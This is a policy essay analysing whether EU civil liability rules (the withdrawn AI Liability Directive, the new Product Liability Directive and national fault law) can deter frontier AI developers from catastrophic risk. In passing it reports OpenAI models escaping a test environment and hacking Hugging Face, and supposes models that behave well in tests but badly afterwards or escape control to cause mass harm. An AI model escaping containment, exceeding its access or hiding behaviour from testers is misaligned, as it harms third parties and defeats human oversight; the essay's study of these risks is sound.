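# Could compensatory liability rules in the EU deter frontier AI developers from catastrophic risk?

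## The European liability rules and the catastrophes in question

Civil liability is the branch of private law under which someone who harms another person may have to pay for the loss. Each of the 27 EU member states has its own rules on when one person owes another damages, and EU legislation harmonises only parts of them. Since 2020 the EU institutions have debated whether those rules suit artificial intelligence, mostly with ordinary accidents in mind. Frontier developers are companies, such as OpenAI and Google, that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Whether the prospect of paying damages gives them a real reason to guard against unlikely but enormous disasters is a harder question.

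### Civil claims and public fines

Suppose a hospital in Lyon lets an AI agent, a program that acts on its own instead of only answering questions, control its drug pumps. The agent sets a rate ten times too high and a patient dies. The family can bring a civil claim, a private lawsuit asking a court to order the developer to pay them. The court will normally award only compensatory damages, which are meant to put the victim back where they would have been without the harm. European courts generally do not award punitive damages, which are added to punish or deter.

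The kind of liability determines what the family must prove. Fault-based liability arises only if the developer fell below the standard of care the law required, for instance by releasing the agent without testing it on pumps. Under the usual national test, given in Recital 3 of the European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022), the claimant has to prove a negligent or intentionally damaging act or omission, and a causal link between that fault and the damage. A developer that took due care therefore owes nothing, however bad the accident. Strict liability removes that defence. In a product case, the family must still show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the death, but it need not show that anyone at the company was at fault.

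Public fines differ from both because a regulator imposes them for breaking a rule, whether or not anyone has been harmed, and the money goes to the public budget. The European Commission noted that the authorisations, checks, monitoring and administrative sanctions in public law aim to prevent damage and do not compensate the injured person. A regulator can also step in before the overdose, while the family can sue for damages only after it. With a single death, this difference in timing affects fairness to the victim, but with a disaster large enough to destroy the defendant or the courts, it could determine whether the law has any effect at all.

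The EU's AI Act belongs to this public side. According to the European Parliament Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), the Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, by their capabilities. A systemic-risk model is a general-purpose model capable enough to fall under the Act's strictest duties for such models. As adopted in 2024, the Act presumed that any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (elementary steps of arithmetic) was in this category. Most frontier developers will have at least one systemic-risk model, but the category is a legal one that doesn't depend on a company's standing relative to its rivals, so a company well behind the leaders can own one too.

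### The directive that the Commission withdrew

In October 2020 the European Parliament passed a resolution, drafted by the German member Axel Voss, calling for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI systems. The Commission responded on 28 September 2022 with the AI Liability Directive (AILD), which covered only fault-based claims. The Commission had considered adding harmonised strict liability and compulsory insurance for especially risky uses, but deferred both to a review due five years after the deadline for national implementation, or about seven years after the directive's entry into force. It did so partly because it reasoned that AI products able to endanger the public at large were not yet widely available. Business opinion also influenced the decision. In the public consultation, most business respondents considered strict liability disproportionate, while consumer groups,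 citizens and academics supported it.

The AILD would have changed only questions of proof. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and could have presumed facts such as fault or causation unless the defendant disproved them. Under Recital 10, national law would still have governed the definitions of fault and causality, the types of damage a victim can recover, the division of liability among several wrongdoers, the calculation of damages and the time limits for suing. With the AILD in force, the family in Lyon would have had a better chance of winning, but the sum and the French standard of care would have been the same.

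For a developer deciding how much to spend on safety, the central fact about the AILD is that it could have raised the probability of having to pay damages but had no provision that would have raised the amount. A developer's expected liability is that probability multiplied by the damages it would have to pay.

The directive's scope had a further limit that matters more for catastrophes than for hospital accidents. Under recital 15, it covered damage only where an AI system's output came between a person's fault and the harm. It did not cover cases in which the system only gave information or advice that a person then considered and acted on. The pump agent falls within this scope. A chatbot that explains to a terrorist how to culture a pathogen seems to fall outside it, so the directive would have done little for claimants in one of the most discussed routes to mass harm.

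The Commission's stated objective for the AILD was to promote the uptake of trustworthy AI by giving people harmed by AI the same protection as people harmed by other products. It did not present the directive as a tool against disasters. It did add that liability rules give companies an economic incentive to prevent damage, but the benefit it estimated in euros was commercial, at between €500 million and €1.1 billion of additional market value.

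Work on the file stopped while the AI Act was under negotiation. In July 2024 the Commission circulated an updated text, the European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2024), to fit the finished Act; "users" of AI systems became "deployers", for example. Two months later came a study by Parliament's research service, which recommended a larger change. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, a running history of the file, the study proposed extending the directive to general-purpose AI, the kind of model frontier developers train, and discussed a mixture of fault-based and strict liability. Neither idea became law. On 11 February 2025 the Commission announced in its annual work programme that it would withdraw the proposal, and on 6 October 2025 it formally did so. (Some writers date the withdrawal to February for this reason.)

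The official explanation was that there was "no foreseeable agreement". The negotiating record supports this fairly well. *When Less Regulation Means More Complexity* (Nannini, 2025) describes governments disagreeing, particularly over the disclosure rules, because Italy, Belgium, Austria and Lithuania had no comparable procedure. France led the opposition and by October 2024 was arguing that the proposal "does not seem justified" alongside existing national law. Czechia pointed out that nobody had produced court cases showing a need for the directive. Even sympathetic governments, including the Netherlands and Sweden, found the text too complicated. In Parliament, the internal market committee called the directive premature and unnecessary in May 2025 and asked the lead committee to propose rejecting it.

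Nannini also attributes the decision to a new Commission keen to cut red tape and to pressure from Washington, since the announcement coincided with the Paris AI summit, where US Vice President JD Vance attacked further regulation. The first factor is plausible, because the Commission itself was campaigning for "simplification". The evidence for the second is mostly the coincidence of dates, and the French objections predated the summit by months. The governments were arguing about court procedure, legal certainty and overlap with existing rules. In Nannini's account, none of them supported or opposed the directive on the basis of whether it would make developers careful.

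According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, the Commission left open the possibility of another approach. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that EU lawmakers were split by October 2026 over bringing such rules back.

### What claimants can use now

Two bodies of law remain. The first is the fault law of the 27 member states, which the withdrawal did not change. By default, a court applies the law of the country where the damage occurred, so a developer whose model causes harm across Europe may face claims under many national laws at once.

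The other is the revised Product Liability Directive (PLD), the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and expressly counts software as a product. It applies to products that a company first places on the EU market, or puts into service there, from 9 December 2026. (A corrigendum of May 2026 corrected the day given in the original text.) The 1985 directive, which was written with physical goods in mind, continues to govern products already on the market by then, including every AI model already released in Europe.

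The PLD is stricter than fault-based liability but covers fewer claimants and fewer kinds of harm. Only natural persons can claim in their own right. They can recover for death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, for damage to property unless they use it exclusively for professional purposes, and for the loss of non-professional data. If an AI agent cripples a factory's control system, the company that owns the factory cannot claim for lost output under the PLD and must rely on national law. Contracts and national statutes cannot cap what the manufacturer owes the injured person. When the developer is based outside the EU, as most frontier developers are, its importer or authorised representative in the EU is also liable.

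A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was under its control. This defence will rarely matter for a simple product like a toaster, but it could matter a great deal for a frontier model, because a dangerous capability that the best available tests miss is close to the typical case that safety researchers worry about. Member states may depart from the defence within limits. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025), a survey updated in August 2026, lists nine countries that have opted to keep it, including Germany and the Netherlands, and one, Finland, whose draft law omits it.

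The PLD is a directive, so it needs national legislation to take effect between private parties. The deadline for that legislation is 9 December 2026, and many governments have been slow. In August, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished. The law firm counted twelve more countries with draft laws and seven, including France and Ireland, that had taken first steps without publishing a draft. It knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. The Bundestag has since voted on Germany's bill, on 8 October, and Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, reports that the new law applies from 9 December, which brings the number of countries on time to at least four. The Dutch and Slovak bills were also well advanced in August, but a country that had not begun by then had less than four months to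 complete the whole process.

If a state misses the deadline, a claimant usually cannot enforce the directive against a private company and has to rely on the older national law. Courts must interpret that law in line with the directive as far as the law's wording allows. The family in Lyon will be in this position if France is late.

### Three sizes of catastrophe

Whether these liability rules can deter a frontier developer depends heavily on the size of the disaster. The threshold is the developer's asset ceiling, the most it can lose to claimants, which equals its assets plus its insurance coverage.

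A payable catastrophe is one whose damages the developer could pay in full. Suppose the pump agent runs in two hundred hospitals and a faulty update reaches all of them on the same night. Four hundred patients die, and the courts award €800 million. A company with €200 billion in assets and insurance could pay that bill, though it would be painful.

A bankrupting catastrophe is one whose damages exceed the developer's assets and insurance cover combined. Suppose criminals use the same company's model to break into the control systems of several national power grids and cut off electricity across central Europe for three weeks in January. If the victims could establish claims worth €2 trillion, they would collect only about a tenth of that. The developer would lose €200 billion, the same amount it would lose if the damage were only €200 billion.

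A terminal catastrophe leaves no claimants or working courts, so the developer pays no damages. An example would be an AI system that escapes its developer's control and releases an engineered pathogen that kills nearly everyone. The developer's managers have a strong personal reason to avoid this outcome, since they would die too, but they would have that reason even if Europe had no liability law.

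These boundaries depend on the developer and the law as well as the physical event. Google could pay for a blackout whose damages might be several times what a start-up is worth. The relevant figure is what courts would award, which can be far below what society loses because some losses give nobody a legal claim.

Whether liability deters developers may therefore depend on the size of the catastrophe. For a payable catastrophe, damages rise with the harm, and the doubts concern proof and the developer's own estimate of the odds. For a bankrupting one, damages stop rising once they reach the value of the developer's assets, so any further harm costs the developer nothing. For a terminal one, there are no damages. Liability may still be relevant to the largest catastrophes, because some precautions help against all three kinds. A developer that tests its agents thoroughly for fear of hospital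 lawsuits might also catch a model that would have escaped. But this overlap does little to encourage precautions that help only against the largest disasters, such as guarding against a model that behaves well in tests and badly afterwards.

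## How the prospect of damages is meant to make a developer careful

The price of an AI model depends on what it cost to build and what it is worth to the buyer, but not on the risk to strangers it might harm. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, started his case for liability from this point in an interview with Filan, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*. He compared AI developers to someone deciding whether to drive to work. The driver pays for the fuel and spends the time, but other people bear much of the risk of a collision. If drivers have to pay for the injuries they cause, they have a reason to slow down, and to stay at home when the trip isn't worth the risk. Weil thinks developers who had to pay for the harm they caused would weigh the risks of their models in the same way.

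The US government has taken up a version of this reasoning. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that liability for creators was "the best way to guarantee safety", according to *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). But the prospect of damages will properly deter a developer only if six premises hold.

| Premise | Section that tests it |
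|---|---|
| The fault test reaches the precautions that matter | How the prospect of damages is meant to make a developer careful; Whether complying with the AI Act shields a developer from claims |
| A valid claim would succeed | What the presumptions of fault and causation add |
| The damages equal the harm | Why European courts compensate and do not punish; Near misses and the missing damages multiplier |
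| The developer can pay them | Losses larger than the developer can pay |
| Someone can sue | Harms for which nobody can sue |
| Firms respond to remote bills | How firms in other industries responded to remote liability |

The premise about the fault test matters only for fault-based liability. The other five matter under strict liability too.

### The cost of care and the cost of harm

In economists' usual simple model, a firm spends an amount x on care. The more it spends, the lower the probability p(x) of an accident, which would cause a loss L. The total cost to society is x + p(x)L, and the best level of care minimizes this sum. At that level, one more euro of care reduces the expected loss by one euro (−p′(x)L = 1).

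A firm that nobody can sue has a financial reason to spend nothing on precaution (x). Under strict liability with full compensation, the firm pays for both x and the expected harm, p(x)L, so the level of precaution that minimises its own costs also minimises society's. Weil sees the main advantage over regulation as being that nobody has to tell the firm what the right precaution is, because he doubts that governments know how to make advanced AI safe, and most of the relevant expertise is inside the companies.

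Suppose a frontier developer has an asset ceiling of €500 billion, and its model has a 0.2% chance each year of causing a catastrophe with losses of €5,000 billion. A precaution that cut this chance to 0.1% would be worth €5 billion a year to society (0.1% of €5,000 billion). In one version, the developer can achieve the cut with a testing programme that costs €100 million a year. In the other, no existing test would help, and the developer would have to delay a release while researchers build better tools, at a cost of €2 billion for the year.

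If the developer does nothing, the expected loss is €10 billion a year. Testing reduces the total, including the cost of the precaution, to €5.1 billion, and delay reduces it to €7 billion. Society should prefer either precaution to doing nothing, and so would a developer that expected to pay for all the harm. The developer in the example could pay for only a tenth of the harm, which changes the calculation, but for now suppose that it could pay in full.

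### How a court decides that a developer was careless

Fault-based liability can make a developer as careful as strict liability does. If a court would consider it careless not to test, the developer can spend €100 million on testing and owe nothing, or save the money and risk claims for a €5,000 billion catastrophe, so it will test. But under fault-based liability, victims of any catastrophe that happens despite the testing bear their own losses.

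The result depends on the court setting the standard in the right place. The best-known formula comes from the American judge Learned Hand, in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose while its attendant was ashore. Hand reasoned that an owner is careless if the burden of a precaution is smaller than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss. In modern versions, courts and economists compare the burden with how much the precaution would reduce the expected loss. By this standard, the developer in the example is careless if it doesn't test or doesn't delay, since the burdens of €100 million and €2 billion are each less than €5 billion.

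European courts rarely do this multiplication openly. The nearest European counterpart is Article 4:102 of the Principles of European Tort Law, which a group of legal scholars published in 2005. The Principles bind no court, but they are a useful summary of what national laws have in common. Under the article, the care a reasonable person would take depends on the value of the interest at stake, the dangerousness of the activity, the foreseeability of the damage, and the availability and cost of precautions, among other factors. These include everything in Hand's formula. The standard also depends on the expertise expected of a person carrying on the activity, so a frontier developer couldn't defend itself by pointing to what an ordinary software company would have known.

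Both tests require an estimate of the probability of catastrophe. Suppose a judge believed that the yearly chance was 0.002% instead of 0.2%, and that testing would halve it. The testing would then be worth only €50 million a year, and a developer that refused to spend €100 million on it would be acting reasonably. Weil acknowledged to Filan that specialists disagree deeply about how likely AI catastrophes are, so a court could hear credible experts disagree about whether the testing was worth its cost.

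Under strict liability, the developer has to estimate the probability of harm when it decides how much to spend on precautions, and the judge only has to establish what happened and who pays. Keith Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke University, relies on this advantage in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026). He warns that negligence cases could force judges and juries to decipher cutting-edge research to decide what reasonable care looks like.

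The fault requirement can also discourage a developer from looking for risks in its models. A commenter in the LessWrong forum discussion *We should push for no fault liability* noted that companies liable only for negligence may prefer not to produce evidence of their models' risks. A developer that releases a model after a worrying test result looks more careless than one that never ran the test. The worry is reasonable, but a court can treat failure to run the test as a breach of duty, at least when other developers run it.

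### Damages only for the harm that carelessness caused

A negligent developer owes damages only for harm its breach caused, as the American legal scholar Marcel Kahan pointed out in 1989, so its expected damages are less than the full expected loss. In the example, testing would halve the yearly chance of catastrophe, so half the catastrophes that an untested model causes would have happened even with testing. The developer's expected damages for not testing are therefore €5 billion, while the expected loss is €10 billion. In general, expected damages are (p(x) − p(x*))L, where x* is the level of care the law required.

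Kahan showed that the incentive still works under this limit as long as courts set the standard correctly. €5 billion is still far more than €100 million, and it equals the precaution's value to society. The limit changes what happens when courts make mistakes. If the standard is too demanding, the firm takes the sensible amount of care anyway and pays damages for the small amount of extra harm, because that is cheaper than complying. If the standard is too lax, the firm only meets it, since it would owe nothing even if an obvious further precaution would have prevented the harm.

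Courts seem more likely to set too lax a standard for frontier AI than too strict a one. A judge without a good theory of how to make a model safe will be tempted to look at what other developers do, and currently none of them knows how to make a highly capable model reliably safe.

It may also be impossible to tell, after a catastrophe, whether testing would have prevented it. If claimants must show that testing would more probably than not have prevented it, they fall just short when testing halves the risk, because the probability is only 50%. The developer's expected damages could then fall from €5 billion to nothing. Whether European rules of proof can solve this problem bears on the premise that a valid claim would succeed.

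### Testing, delay and research not done

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil's main complaint about negligence is that courts applying it examine too little of what developers do. Suppose OpenAI carried out the standard safety training, adversarial testing and evaluations before releasing GPT-5, and someone then got round the safeguards and used the model to run a massive internet scam. Weil thinks OpenAI would probably not be liable, even if its engineers had known that the safeguards were unlikely to hold. He compares this with an SUV accident, where a court will ask whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the driver needed such a large vehicle or whether the trip was worth the danger to other people.

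The standard analysis of this problem comes from the economist Steven Shavell, who in 1980 distinguished the care a firm takes each time it does something dangerous from its activity level, which is how much of the dangerous thing it does. Courts applying a fault test mostly examine care. A firm that meets the standard of care therefore ignores the harm that remains and does too much of the activity. A strictly liable firm has a reason to do less because it pays for that remaining harm.

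In the example, the tested model still has a 0.1% chance of causing the catastrophe each year, so its expected harm is €5 billion a year. If the model earns €4 billion a year, a developer under fault-based liability would pay €100 million for the testing, owe nothing more, and keep offering the model. Under strict liability, a developer that could pay the damages in full would expect to lose more than €1 billion a year and would withdraw the model.

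Shavell's result supports strict liability most clearly when victims can do little to protect themselves, as is largely true of people who lose electricity in a blackout caused by an AI system. When victims can protect themselves, strict liability with no reduction in damages for their own conduct gives them too little reason to do so. For example, a hospital that lets an agent run its drug pumps can set a maximum dose.

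Weil's description of American law may be too narrow on whether a court would treat a developer's decision to release a model as careless in itself, and it doesn't fully apply to Europe. In a 2009 case about a car whose airbags had gone off by mistake, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that if no feasible design can remove a product's danger, whether the manufacturer may put it on the market at all depends on weighing the nature, extent and likelihood of the risk against the product's benefits. A German court can therefore ask whether a product should have been sold at all, which is the kind of question Weil says an American court won't ask about driving a car.

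Industry custom needn't settle the matter either. Hand himself decided in 1932 that tugboat owners could be careless for having no working radio to receive storm warnings, although most of the industry did without one. A developer that skipped the €100 million programme could lose on the same reasoning even if all its rivals had skipped it. So I would not go as far as

 Weil, who writes that developers are liable only if they omit well-established precautions.

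Delay is a harder case because a claimant would have to show that a reasonable developer would have waited, that the better tools would have arrived in time, and that those tools would have revealed the danger. German law allows the argument, but a judge would have to accept a forecast about research before finding that a company should have given up €2 billion.

A court seems even less likely to find that a developer breached its duty of care by scaling too fast. Scaling means training successive models with more and more computing power, and it happens long before any particular accident. The claimant would need to say how fast a careful developer would have gone, and the developer could reply that a rival would have built a similar model a few months later. The claimant's best argument would probably be that the developer broke its own commitment, since several developers have published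 policies that commit them to pause if a model becomes too dangerous for their safeguards. The claimant could then point to a specific precaution that the developer failed to take, and use the policy as evidence that the developer itself thought the precaution reasonable.

Fault-based liability gives developers almost no incentive to do safety research that nobody has done. Under the Principles, the required care depends partly on which precautions are available, and a technique that doesn't exist isn't available. Strict liability doesn't fully solve this problem. Weil concedes that safety research is a public good, which developers will underfund even if they expect to pay for all the harm they cause. Suppose a research programme costs €8 billion and would save each of five developers €5 billion in expected damages. The programme is worth €25 billion in total, but no developer would pay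 for it alone. Weil suggests prizes and subsidies for such research.

Weil makes a similar point about "best practices". During the 2024 debate over SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, Anthropic supported holding a company liable if its safety protocol fell short of best practices and this contributed to a catastrophe. Weil replied that even the best known practices may not be good enough, in which case the responsible choice may be not to deploy. This is the most convincing part of his case, because a fault test works well when taking care makes an activity safe, and nobody can promise that it does for the most capable models.

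### The case for keeping fault

Critics of strict liability worry that it would suppress useful innovation. Weil answers that if a model's benefits exceed its risks, the developer and its customers should be willing to cover the expected damages, through higher prices if necessary. Liability would slow development only when the expected harm approached the benefits, which is when society should want caution.

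The answer assumes that the developer can collect most of the benefits, which it often can't. If the model that earns €4 billion also produces €3 billion of benefits that nobody pays the developer for, such as medical discoveries that other companies build on, society gains almost €2 billion a year from it even after the €5 billion of expected harm. A strictly liable developer would still withdraw the model, because it would have to pay for all the harm to outsiders but wouldn't be paid for the benefits to them. How much this matters depends on the size of those benefits, and for frontier AI both the benefits and the harms are very uncertain.

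Strict liability would be hardest on developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. These developers earn nothing from most copies and cannot monitor or recall them. If they were strictly liable for whatever people did with the copies, any company with assets to lose might stop releasing such models. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) lists three drawbacks of strict liability, which are that it might not work, that it might curtail open-source development, and that it might push AI companies into their customers' markets. The last is presumably because a company that must pay for its customers' mistakes would rather run the service itself. Supporters can answer that the law should discourage the release of dangerous models that nobody can recall.

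A model's behaviour depends on both its developer and the business using it. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that there are few precedents for dividing responsibility between them. If only the developer pays, the hospital in Lyon has less reason to put a limit on its pumps.

This seems a weaker objection than the one about innovation, because the law already has a way to divide damages among the responsible parties. Under joint and several liability, which Weil discussed with Filan, the claimant can collect the whole sum from any one of them, and that party can then recover the others' shares. Fault-based liability has its own difficulty with control, because if an autonomous agent does damage even though both the developer and the hospital were careful, the victim gets nothing from either.

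### The development-risk defence

The PLD makes manufacturers strictly liable, which appears to avoid these arguments. But its exception for defects that nobody could have discovered (the development-risk defence) brings back part of the fault test.

This defence is narrower than one of due care. In a 1997 case against the United Kingdom, the EU's Court of Justice held that the equivalent defence in the 1985 directive depends on the most advanced accessible knowledge, whatever the manufacturer itself knew and whatever its industry usually did. A developer therefore gains nothing under this rule by declining to test. But AI developers keep many secrets, and the rule counts only accessible knowledge. If one laboratory has found a way to detect a hidden danger and has told nobody, a rival could probably still use the defence.

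The defence fails in the testing version of the example, because a known test would have revealed the danger, but it may well succeed in the delay version, because the tools needed to reveal it didn't exist yet. Much like fault law, the PLD therefore gives a developer little reason to wait for better science before releasing a model.

The prospect of damages gives a developer more reason to be careful after release. The development risk defence also depends on whether anyone could have discovered the defect while the product was still under the manufacturer's control, and control can include the ability to supply updates. A developer that runs its model on its own servers would probably lose the defence once there was a test that could reveal the defect, so it has a reason to keep up with new research and retest old models. The developer of an open-weight model may lose control on the day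 of release, which would oddly leave it with the more generous defence. The Product Liability Directive (PLD) also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

There is a good argument against applying the defence so generously to frontier models. In 1995 Germany's Federal Court of Justice refused it to the seller of a reusable mineral-water bottle that exploded and injured a child, because manufacturers knew that such bottles could have dangerous flaws, even if they couldn't find the flaw in a particular bottle. A claimant could argue that the danger from AI was also known, even if nobody could detect it in a particular model, because researchers and developers have warned for years that a model might behave well in tests and badly afterwards. The developer would reply that the bottle had a manufacturing fault, whereas every copy of its model was exactly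 as designed. No court has settled which argument is better, and Finland's draft law would avoid the question by omitting the defence.

### The strict-liability proposals of 2026

Interest in a stricter rule grew after OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability with reduced safeguards when they escaped their isolated environment. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* confirms that nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. According to Porcaro, OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that it was responsible.

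Porcaro used the incident to argue that American courts should treat advanced AI as an ultrahazardous activity, like blasting with dynamite, which remains dangerous even when everyone is careful. The company hosting a model and the person using it could then be jointly and severally liable without proof of carelessness. He admits the argument "isn't a slam-dunk", because courts developed the doctrine for injuries and property damage, and most hacking causes financial loss or exposes data. He also presents it as a modest reform for everyday harms that would not relieve fears of human extinction.

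Weil also wants courts to apply this doctrine, but they may be reluctant. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, predicted with some qualification in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that courts would not impose strict liability on AI makers under current law. In some European countries, judges have even less freedom to extend strict liability. German courts, for example, leave it to the legislature to create new forms of it. The Principles of European Tort Law contain a general rule of strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, but they are only a scholarly proposal.

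Legislation would avoid that obstacle. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, has drafted a model bill for American lawmakers (*Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*, 2026). It would make frontier developers strictly liable, with no need to prove a defect, if their model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, significantly disrupted critical infrastructure, or caused at least $1 billion in property damage. The bill covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the threshold in the EU's AI Act. Developers of open-weight models would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm during the five years after release.

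This bill would cover the faulty update that killed four hundred hospital patients, but not the single death in Lyon. The threshold answers part of the innovation objection, since developers would face no new liability for ordinary accidents. But a developer could be strictly liable for 100 deaths, yet liable for 99 only if fault or a defect were proved.

US Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October (Targeted News Service). The bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Stanciuc reports that developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, which is strict liability in the full sense.

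A rival Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy is closer to a fault rule. By Stanciuc's account, it would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills, so a developer that had set such limits could cause damage and not have to pay. Hawley put his view more broadly at a hearing in September, saying "if you break it, you pay for it" (Liu 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

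OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also floated a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, according to Stanciuc, who was relaying a report in Politico. Stanciuc did not indicate whether the liability would be strict, so the report does not show that Altman supports strict liability. His company has also backed a state bill that would limit liability for catastrophic harm, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*.

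In the European Parliament's October debate, the Maltese Socialist Alex Agius Saliba asked the Commission to bring back the AILD, which would have kept the fault test. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a broader liability act that would also cover the testing and development of AI. That would fill a gap, because a manufacturer is not liable under the PLD if it proves that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service. If an unreleased model escaped from a laboratory's internal test and damaged a European power grid, the victims would probably have to rely on national fault law and show that the developer had been careless.

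## What the presumptions of fault and causation add

A developer can cause a death through carelessness and still win in court if the victim's family cannot prove what happened. If only half of valid claims succeed, the developer's expected liability is half what it would be with perfect evidence. Lawmakers can narrow this gap with evidentiary presumptions like those in the AILD.

Under ordinary fault law, the family in Lyon bears the burden of proof. According to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022), which accompanied the AILD, a few member states presume fault once the victim has proved the damage and the causal link. Since a 1968 case about a contaminated chicken vaccine, German manufacturers have also had to disprove fault once the victim shows that a defect in their product caused the harm. Elsewhere the family may need to know what happened inside both the model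 and the company. The Commission predicted that this could be prohibitively difficult, but it knew of no court case in which the problem had arisen, because most of the AI systems it had in mind were not yet on the market.

### Getting at the developer's records

Article 3 of the AILD, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)496*, would have let victims seek evidence about high-risk AI systems even before they sued. The family would first ask the developer for the relevant records, such as the pump agent's test results. If the developer refused, the family could ask a court to order it to preserve the records or hand them over, provided they presented enough facts to make a claim plausible. The order could go only as far as was necessary and proportionate, with protection for trade secrets and national security information.

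If a developer disobeyed such an order once the family had sued, the court would presume the breach of duty that the evidence was meant to prove. If the developer withheld its test records, for example, the court could presume that it had not tested properly, though the developer could still try to prove otherwise. Refusing the family's first, private request would not have triggered the presumption, according to the recitals in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024).

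The family would have needed some evidence to get more. Cristina Frattone warns in *Anatomy of a Fall* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) that the plausibility requirement could have overwhelmed claimants. In *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a 2025 study for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee, Bertolini objects that the penalty for withholding evidence covered only fault, although causation can be just as hard to prove. A developer could therefore have benefited from withholding records if they showed both that it had skipped the pump tests and that those tests would have caught the error. It would in effect have conceded the first point but could still have contested the second. The tactic would have carried some risk, because national courts have other ways to enforce their orders.

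Article 3 also covered only evidence that the defendant had, so a developer that never ran a test would have had no results to disclose. The AI Act limits this problem for high-risk systems by requiring their providers to keep documentation and logs.

### The part of causation that a court would presume

Article 4 of the AILD split causation into two links. In Lyon, the first runs from the developer's fault (releasing the agent without testing it on pumps) to the agent's output (a rate ten times too high), and the second runs from that output to the patient's death. The court would have presumed only the first link, and only under three conditions:

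1. The family proved that the developer had breached a duty of care directly intended to protect against the damage that occurred, or the court presumed the breach under Article 3.
2. It was reasonably likely, in the circumstances, that the breach had influenced the output.
3. The family proved that the output had led to the death.

The recitals illustrate the first two conditions. A developer's failure to file documents with an authority would not count in a claim for physical injury, because the filing duty does not directly protect against such injury. If someone breached a duty to keep a system within set limits and the damage happened outside those limits, it would be reasonably likely that the breach influenced the system's output. The developer could rebut the presumption by showing that its fault could not have caused the damage.

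A claim against the provider of a high-risk system could rely only on breaches of certain AI Act requirements, such as those on training data, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The court would not apply the presumption if the provider showed that the claimant could reasonably obtain enough evidence and expertise to prove the causal link. For all other AI systems, the presumption applied only if the court considered the causal link excessively difficult to prove.

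Bertolini finds the arrangement circular. When a partly automated car leaves the road, the victim has to establish whether the system or the driver was responsible before the presumption helps, and that may be the hardest question in the case. This criticism is sound, but Bertolini goes too far in claiming that the presumption required a breach of an AI-specific duty. That is true of providers of high-risk systems, but in other cases it could be any protective duty under EU or national law, and the recitals give traffic rules as an example. The difference matters to frontier developers because many claims against them would rest on the general duty to take reasonable care.

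### Whether the rules reached general-purpose models

Disclosure under Article 3 of the AILD had to concern a "specific high-risk AI system". The AI Act classifies systems as high-risk by their use, for instance in a medical device or in recruitment, so a general-purpose model does not qualify just by being very capable. Even a systemic-risk model could therefore fall outside this rule.

The rule could have covered a frontier developer indirectly, when someone built a high-risk system on its model. The pump agent would probably count as such a system. But if the hospital had given a general agent control of the pumps, the AI Act might treat the hospital as the provider of the resulting high-risk system, and the family would ask the hospital for records first. The Act's definition of a provider also includes developers of general-purpose models, so a court might have ordered the developer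 to disclose what it knew about that system, though the AILD did not settle whether it could.

Even this indirect route is unavailable in the blackout example, because the criminals' copy of the model is not a medical device, a recruitment tool or anything else on the high-risk list. Neither is a model that escapes during a laboratory's internal test. Claimants in both cases would have had to rely on national disclosure rules, which are weak in several countries. They could still have asked for the presumption of causation, which was not limited to high-risk systems.

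Legal scholars disagreed about whether to close this gap, and one appears to have changed position. Hacker (2022) argued that general-purpose models should face high-risk liability only in specific high-risk uses. But the Parliament study (Hacker, 2024) recommended extending the directive's provisions on high-risk systems to general-purpose AI, according to Inside Privacy's *The EU Considers Changing the EU AI Liability Directive*.

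### What the PLD offers instead

The PLD has comparable rules in Articles 9 and 10, and for general-purpose models they reach further.

| | AILD (withdrawn) | PLD |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure covers | High-risk AI systems | Any product within the directive, including software |
| Claimants can ask | Before suing, if the developer has refused | After suing, unless national law allows it earlier |
| If the defendant withholds evidence, the court presumes | A breach of duty | A defect |
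| Causal link the court can presume | From the fault to the AI's output | From the defect to the damage |

Claimants must normally prove the defect, the damage and the causal link. But the court presumes a defect in three situations: the defendant withholds evidence, the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of damage in question, or the product obviously malfunctions in ordinary or foreseeable use. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect.

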